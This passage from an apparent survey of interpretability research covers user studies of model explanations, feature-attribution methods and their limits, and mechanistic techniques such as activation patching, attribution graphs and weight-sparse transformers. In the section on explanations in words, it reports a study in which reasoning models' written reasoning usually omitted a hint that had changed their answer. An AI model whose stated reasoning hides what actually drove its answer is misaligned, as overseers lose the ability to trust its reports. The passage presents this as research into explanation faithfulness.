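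The task contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. Participants found 2.5 of the six on average. Most recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. They did much worse on the four problems hidden in the features, catching them only 11 times out of a possible 44. Four participants questioned the spike at 38, but another accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

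Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, and showed some of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People using additive models read the charts more accurately, more confidently and with less effort than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. But the wrong names made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated its readiness above neutral.

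Few people could explain what the charts measured. Only 1.9% accurately described the score axis on the single-feature curves, and about 48% did not understand it at all. This is a demanding test, since someone can see that a curve rises without being able to define its units. But a person who mistakes a feature's contribution for the model's whole prediction will also misjudge the size of that contribution. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

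*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 119 practitioners that compared such tools with an ordinary workflow without them. People who had static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers concluded that people settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. Because the chart group spent so much less time, the experiment doesn't show how well people would read the charts if they studied them for as long as the control group worked.

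Doctors did better in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* by Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020). They correctly judged 83% of two-choice statements about important properties of a model's risk curves, and typically felt certain they had understood them, though complicated curves were harder to interpret. The doctors' results are compatible with the findings about data scientists, because the statements directed the doctors to particular properties of each curve, whereas the data scientists had to notice most of the problems for themselves.

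### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that people can learn to read new kinds of charts, but interactions between features remain difficult. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model in which the curve for one feature can depend on the values of others. After instructions, 25 people ranging from novices to experts answered 83.2% of warm-up questions correctly. In *FINCH* (2025), experienced machine-learning users learned to use a new tool with some help, but struggled most with its display of interactions.

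Finding faults also remains hard. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), researchers added faults to an AI system. Only two participants found a fault using SHAP, and only one did using LIME, another method for explaining trained models.

However, a good display can help people notice a problem. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five ways of presenting biased models to non-experts. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Changing the display to improve understanding also reduced trust, which supports a causal link between the two. So higher trust is not a reliable sign that an explanation has worked.

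Explanations can increase trust in a model even when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people, where explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including incorrect ones. People working with the AI still did better overall than the AI alone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that explanations also increase people's reliance on language models' answers, both right and wrong.

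### What a test of readers can establish

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes a model's formal properties, which can be established mathematically, from claims that people can predict its behaviour on new inputs, which require studies with human participants. For example, an additive model has no hidden interactions even if nobody can read its curves, but the claim that doctors can understand it has to be tested with doctors.

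A user study measures how well a particular audience performs a task with a given display and amount of time. Most people in these experiments had minutes or hours, so their failures don't establish that an expert who studied the same model for months would fail too. Success doesn't show that people understand the model either, since a person can follow a worksheet correctly without knowing why the model works. Slack and colleagues treat their two tasks as a minimum, arguing that a model shouldn't count as interpretable if people can't do even these.

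Researchers can apply similar tests to explanations of deep networks. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour, how much it helps them fix errors, and whether different people interpret it the same way. The first two measures compare people who have the explanation with people who don't. Without that comparison, people might score well only because the model was easy to predict.

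Because human studies are expensive, some researchers use language models in place of human participants. *ConSim* (2025) shows a language model examples and explanations, then scores how well it predicts another model's outputs. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make such predictions without using the explanations. In that case, a high score doesn't establish that the explanation helped the language model, let alone that it would help a person.

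The human experiments support a narrower claim about simple models and networks than the popular one. A small, visible linear model helps people predict its output, and people can work out the effect of a changed input more easily in a logistic regression than in a small network. But making a model visible or simple does not reliably lead people to follow its good advice or notice its mistakes. A hospital that adopts a readable model would still need to set aside time for someone with medical knowledge, like the researchers who recognised the asthma pattern, to check its curves.

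## Explanations made after training, and their limits

People who already have an accurate network often want to explain its predictions without replacing it with an additive model. They usually use feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number, its attribution, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to a single prediction. If the network combines features, the method has to divide their joint effects among them, and there is more than one way to do that.

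### What the main methods compute

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. Backpropagation computes it for every feature at once. Shading each pixel of a photograph by the size of its gradient gives a saliency map.

A gradient can miss the effect of a large change. Suppose a loan score rises with income and then levels off. For a rich applicant, the gradient for income is zero, although the score would be much lower if their income were small. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image. It averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and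 the baseline.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts hidden, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
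4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are visible, using at most K parts. Its weights are the explanation.

The copies are sampled at random, so the explanation is also partly random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a prediction, reveal the features one at a time in some order and record how much the output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting method SHAP. With M features, the formula is

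φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

Here v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature's effect is at least as large in every combination of features. They also showed that LIME's linear fit gives Shapley values with a particular weighting of the altered copies of the input, but not with LIME's usual weighting.

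### Dividing the credit for a product

The function f = x₁x₂ shows how these methods differ. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Raising either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. The LIME values in the table come from a fit to all four combinations of hidden and visible features, in which the weight of a copy of the input halves with each hidden feature.

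| Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide the feature alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All of these numbers are correct. If x₁ comes first, revealing it adds 0 and revealing x₂ then adds 1. In the opposite order the amounts swap, so each feature's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. LIME's result depends on how quickly the weights fall as more features are hidden. If each hidden feature multiplies a copy's weight by a, both features get 1/(1 + a), which is 0.5 when all copies count equally and approaches 1 when only the closest ones matter.

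An additive function doesn't have this problem. If f = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), then moving x₁ from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by the same amount whether or not x₂ has moved. Revealing, hiding, integrated gradients and Shapley values all attribute that amount to x₁. The gradient can still differ, because it measures a slope. For x₁² at x₁ = 3, the change from a baseline of zero is 9, while the slope is 6. For x₁x₂, the four-point interaction test from earlier gives 1, which is the whole output, so neither feature contributes anything on its own.

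Requiring the credit to add up correctly doesn't determine how to split it. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Shapley values again give each feature half, but integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects to equal splits because they ignore the shape of the function between the two inputs being compared.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. SHAP usually compares an input with a population rather than a single point. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for 90% of people and x₂ is 1 for 10%, independently. The function treats the two features identically, but for a person with both, SHAP gives x₁ only 0.055 and x₂ 0.855, because x₁ was already likely to be 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that none is free of such assumptions, and ask researchers to report the ones they made.

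### Shapley values as a compressed additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly what a Shapley value contains. Any function can be written as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on, if one allows enough terms. There are many ways to do this, as the earlier example of exchanging content between curves and pair terms showed, but each definition of v(S) picks out one of them. The Shapley value of feature i is then

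φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (all pair terms with i) + ⅓ (all three-way terms with i) + …

Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the features involved. If the model has no interactions, only fᵢ remains, and SHAP recovers the model's own centred curves. This holds even when the features are correlated, if SHAP fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. If it instead uses only values that are typical given the visible ones, the result holds only when the features are independent.

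Reducing a model with interactions to one Shapley value per feature loses information. For x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of x₁ is ½ − ½ = 0, even though x₁ affects the output whenever x₂ and x₃ differ. A list of Shapley values also can't show whether a model is a sum of separate effects or includes interactions.

One remedy is to report the interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a separate number to every group of up to n features. For x₁x₂ with n = 2, each feature alone gets 0 and the pair gets 1, which describes the function correctly. But the number of groups grows quickly, and interactions among many features are hard to measure. On an artificial checkerboard pattern, the researchers could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it would have required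 an impractical number of samples.

They also found that a k-nearest-neighbours classifier had very high-order interactions. Yet its procedure is simple, and its predictions are easy to explain by showing the stored examples behind them. This is a reason to be cautious about treating interactions as the only obstacle to understanding.

Di Cecco points out that the interaction penalty described earlier pushes a network towards an additive model, the case where SHAP values match its curves. Anyone who trains a network this way can therefore measure how far to trust its SHAP values, but the penalty changes the network and doesn't explain the original one.

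### Testing saliency maps on random networks

An edge detector, which just marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without using a network. A saliency map that highlights the bird may therefore look convincing without reflecting anything a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps have this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

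The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them, which it did with over 95% accuracy on those images but no better than chance on new ones. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't help find faults in the network.

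Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave nearly the same map after all the weights were randomized. Its maps were also among the most similar to an edge detector's.

After randomisation, the positive and negative attributions from integrated gradients no longer matched the original ones, and the rank correlation fell to about zero, but the bird was still visible. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so the image itself is part of the map. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background will show up even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

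Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images were partly to blame. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks where the two networks should respond to different things. In one task, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted that object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so the method passed.

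This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, at least in tasks built to separate the objects. For ordinary photographs, though, a user would still see much the same map whether the network worked or not. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that passing such a test means little, because even doubtful methods can pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the tests on images and text and found, like the original study, that methods that don't modify the gradients are sensitive to random weights.

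### When methods disagree

Two methods that pass a sanity check can still disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an input.

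For a network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word was a feature. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

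Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, and it is not specific to neural networks. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed closely with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which measure contributions. But the two groups disagreed for every model, including logistic regression. Suppose a model gives age a weight of 0.7. For a patient whose age equals the baseline age, the gradient is 0.7 and the contribution is zero, and both are correct.

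Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that when two methods address the same kind of question, they can differ only in how they treat interactions and dependence between features. They propose dividing the possible inputs into regions where both effects are small. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that reveals only x₁ gives it no credit on average, while a method that hides only x₁ credits it with the full 3x₁x₂. Among cases where x₂ is 1, both methods give 3x₁. Splitting the inputs by the value of x₂ replaces one confused explanation with two short ones, but a network with many interactions may need too many regions for anyone to read.

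*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, which is to train networks so that the explanation methods agree. However, agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

Retraining causes a different kind of conflict, because two equally accurate models can each rely on a different member of a closely correlated pair of features, as in the earlier example of duplicated features. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it can't also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that explanations of accurate models also differ on which features matter when the models are of different types, and proves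 that more data won't remove this difference if the true pattern contains an interaction. As in the flu example, each explanation may still describe its own model correctly.

People who use these tools seldom have a principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their answers, the practitioners relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or admitted they did not know what to do.

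### Large attributions and the effect of a change

People often read a positive attribution as meaning that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many methods this inference can be no better than guessing. A model with one feature is enough to see why. Compare these two functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

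f(x) = x

g(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so Shapley values and integrated gradients give the feature an attribution of 1 in each. This attribution reflects only the net change from the baseline. But g rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, so raising x slightly from 1 decreases g, while it increases f.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. *Linearity* means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof makes two assumptions:

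1. The feature can vary within some interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, one can keep a model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjust it elsewhere to give the attribution any value. Suppose a rule uses attributions to decide whether to recommend raising a feature, and it recommends this at least 80% of the time for every model where raising the feature would help. Then there are some models where raising the feature would not help, but the rule still recommends it at least 80% of the time.

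This is a worst case, and trained networks might avoid it. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used attributions to predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

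Attribution fails in the one-feature example because a single number can't describe a curve that rises and then falls. Feature mixing can't be the cause, since there is only one feature. An additive model's attributions have the same limitation, but its graph would show the fall immediately. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust this kind of summary, but it doesn't settle what one can learn from a fuller description.

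Bilodeau and colleagues, like Krishnan, recommend deciding what to learn about a model and then testing it directly by running the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, detecting over 90% of real responses with no false alarms. The method requires that the model's output not change too abruptly as the input changes, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but it provides a guarantee that the popular methods lack.

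Attributions can still help people spot possible problems in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation highlighted words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism, so the classifier would probably fail on text from elsewhere. A rough explanation was enough to reveal this problem, which the accuracy score did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that LIME cannot explain a model faithfully when the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

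### The cost of an exact answer

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires the model's average output for every possible set of visible features. That is 1,024 sets for 10 features and over a billion for 30. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature and its average.

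Other exact explanations are easier to compute for simple models. Suppose a model whose features are all 0 or 1 rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks whether any combination of features would be accepted. For a linear model, we can set each feature to whichever value raises the score and check whether the total is high enough for acceptance, and for a decision tree, we can check whether any leaf is labeled "accept".

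Even with one hidden layer, it can be extremely hard to determine whether a network ever accepts an input. Consider the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each variable is 0 or 1. The unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such unit for each of a thousand conditions and accept exactly when all the units are 0. Determining whether it ever accepts then means determining whether all the conditions can hold at once, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

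*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) found several explanation questions computationally harder to answer for multilayer networks than for linear models or trees. This gives some mathematical support to the popular contrast between readable models and black boxes. However, *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan et al., 2025) showed that additive models can be hard to explain as well, which fits the earlier result about interaction terms. These results describe worst cases, and a trained network may be easier to explain than the hardest one of its size.

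### Explanations in words

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of attributions. Lipton's warning about plausible but misleading explanations applies especially here, because training on human text and human approval rewards explanations that sound right. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model processes this text as further input, so the text can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that also affected it.

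Researchers can test for such omissions by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

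These models were from early 2025, and the hints were artificial. The models could also often answer the questions without writing anything down, so their written reasoning might be more complete on problems that require long calculations. But the result shows that a written explanation cannot be treated as a full record of what influenced an answer. As with attributions, the researchers checked the explanations by altering the input and observing the output, which they could do only because they already knew which influence to look for.

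## Recovering mechanisms from inside a trained network

Attribution methods and a model's own written reasoning describe a network from the outside. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to work out how the network's parts produce its behaviour. It therefore tests the last step of the feature-mixing argument, the claim that nobody can understand a network from its parts.

Whether that step holds depends on how much a researcher has to recover. Finding a part that matters is the easiest task, since it only requires showing that interfering with the part changes the output. Explaining one behaviour requires knowing what several parts do and how they work together. Explaining the whole model would require doing this for everything it does. Researchers have found many parts that matter and explained a modest number of behaviours, but nobody has explained the whole of a large language model.

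### Activation patching

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposals on the network and revise those that fail. A common test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

The XOR network is small enough to patch by hand. When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. If we keep both inputs at 1 but replace h₂ with 0, its value when only x₁ is 1, the output becomes 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. The change from 0 to 2 shows that h₂ affects the output here. But the patch puts the network in a state that no input produces, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.

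In a language model, researchers usually patch attention heads, feedforward layers or the connections between them. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

1. **Choose a measure.** The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". A difference of 3.56 means that the model considers "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".
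2. **Write a donor prompt.** Use the same sentence with three different names, so that no name appears twice.
3. **Run the donor prompt** and save the activations.
4. **Run the original prompt again**, but replace one head's output with the saved one. The later layers then compute their activations from the altered input.
5. **Compare the results.** If the logit difference falls a lot, the head was carrying information that the donor prompt lacks. Repeat this for the other heads.

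Some researchers insert an average over many prompts, or zero, in place of the donor's activation.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. They began at the output and worked backwards, patching one route at a time to find which heads affected the answer and which earlier heads affected those. The result was a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

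1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. They include induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An induction head then attends to "Sally".
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the next group of heads pay less attention to "John".
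3. Heads called name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circuit as 963 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. On new prompts, the circuit's answers agreed with the full model's 99% of the time.

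Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously done little took over their function. Hu and colleagues point out that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. Patching a head therefore measures how the rest of the model responds as well as what the head does, so a small effect doesn't establish that the head is unimportant.

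Because finding circuits by hand is slow, researchers have automated the search. ACDC works backwards from the output, deleting each connection whose signal can be replaced with hardly any change to the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once, multiplying the change in each connection's signal by the gradient. Like other gradient-based estimates, these can be wrong when the change is large.

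The name circuit is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument. A name mover head reads a residual stream that every earlier layer has added to, so its input is thoroughly mixed, yet people can state what the head does and test that statement. But the explanation covers only one kind of sentence, and it describes how heads move information between positions without explaining the feedforward layers.

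### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that includes the feedforward layers. The method replaces the neurons in those layers with more readable features and graphs how those features lead from a prompt to the model's answer.

1. **Train a replacement.** A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to produce the same outputs as the feedforward layers, using only a few active features at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
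2. **Correct it for one prompt.** Run the original model on the prompt and record how its attention heads distributed their attention. Hold this fixed in the replacement, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as error terms. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
3. **Draw the graph.** The active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs are the nodes. The arrows are the effects of one node on another.
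4. **Simplify it.** Remove the nodes that contribute little, and group the features that seem to mean the same thing.
5. **Test it.** Suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention makes the effects additive. The total input to a feature t is

bₜ + Σ aₛ × wₛₜ, summed over the earlier nodes s

where bₜ is a constant, aₛ is the activation of node s on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. Each product is one arrow. On a single prompt, a feature's input can therefore be read like the log odds of a logistic regression, as a sum of separate contributions. On another prompt, the attention and the active features will differ, and so will the graph.

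A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas and for a state activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that does not appear in its output. The graph also contains a route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the two-step account is only part of the mechanism.

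The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, the published findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to understand. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. The corrected replacement always matches the original, but partly because it includes unexplained error terms.

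Holding attention fixed also leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) identify this as a weakness of attribution graphs in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They report that later work has made progress in explaining attention, but that the resulting circuits are seldom simple because many heads contribute.

### Weights between readable features

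The connections between features, called virtual weights, could in principle describe the model on all inputs at once, without a new graph for every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why these weights are hard to read even when every feature has a clear meaning.

The earlier triangle of three features in two units illustrates the problem. Suppose one layer writes feature 1 along the direction (1, 0), and a later layer reads feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87). The strength of the connection between them is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This weight exists only because three directions have to share two dimensions, and the model may have no use for it, but it looks as if feature 1 suppresses feature 2.

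Turner and colleagues call virtual weights between features interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, which suggested interference but didn't prove it. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer, where they could list the virtual weights and score each by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. If researchers could identify interference weights reliably, they might delete them and leave a much simpler set of connections. This would solve a problem that sparse autoencoders leave open, since a dictionary of features doesn't show which connections between them matter.

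### Training transformers with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed unreadable weights more directly, by training models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero wherever a component reads or writes.

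The models learned to predict Python code. To test them, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At the same loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary, dense model of similar ability.

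The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (individual neurons, or single numbers that a component reads or writes) and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it:

1. One neuron in the first feedforward layer activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
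3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit could do the task on its own, and deleting it from the otherwise intact network severely damaged performance.

A model's circuit for closing lists made it possible to predict an error that someone watching only the outputs might not have thought to look for. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. If each bracket counts as 1, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2. Among 40 tokens they average 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

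These successes are narrow. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The main components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the task uses. The main components of the list circuit have 283, and the researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. On harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

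A larger obstacle is that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had also not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models will probably never match the abilities of the best dense ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the dense model's prediction as expected. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon.

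The sparse models also bear on the second premise, that a weight has no meaning of its own. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights in two weight-sparse transformers, and in dense models for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The weights fixed at zero need no explanation because they do nothing. Explaining a weight still requires knowing what it connects, as in the XOR network. But unreadable weights evidently result from how people usually train transformers and are not inevitable.

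### Splitting trained weights into components

A sparse model has to be trained from scratch. Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained network and tries to write its weights as a sum of simpler pieces, each responsible for one job. Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It looks for pieces that meet three conditions:

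- The pieces add up to the network's original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed for any one input, so removing the others leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The earlier network with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ provides an example. Its table of weights is [1 1; 1 −1], and here are two ways to split it:

[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1]

[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 −1]

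The first line has one piece for each input, and the second has one piece for each hidden unit. All four pieces are equally simple. If usually only one of the inputs is nonzero, the division by inputs is better, because a case with x₂ = 0 needs only the piece for x₁, while the division by hidden units always needs both pieces. If both inputs are always nonzero, the second condition gives no reason to prefer either division. The method therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

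Every piece in APD was as large as the whole network, so a hundred pieces needed a hundred times the memory. APD was also sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Each SPD piece is a table formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, so a piece with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries but takes only 2,000 numbers to store.

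SPD also learns how much each piece matters for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then weakens the pieces at random, keeping those with an importance of 1 at full strength and letting those with an importance of 0 take any strength between 0 and 1. Training penalises both importance and changes in the output, so a piece counts as unimportant only if the network gives nearly the same output at any strength of that piece. This is a stricter test than removing the piece once, which could succeed because two errors happened to cancel.

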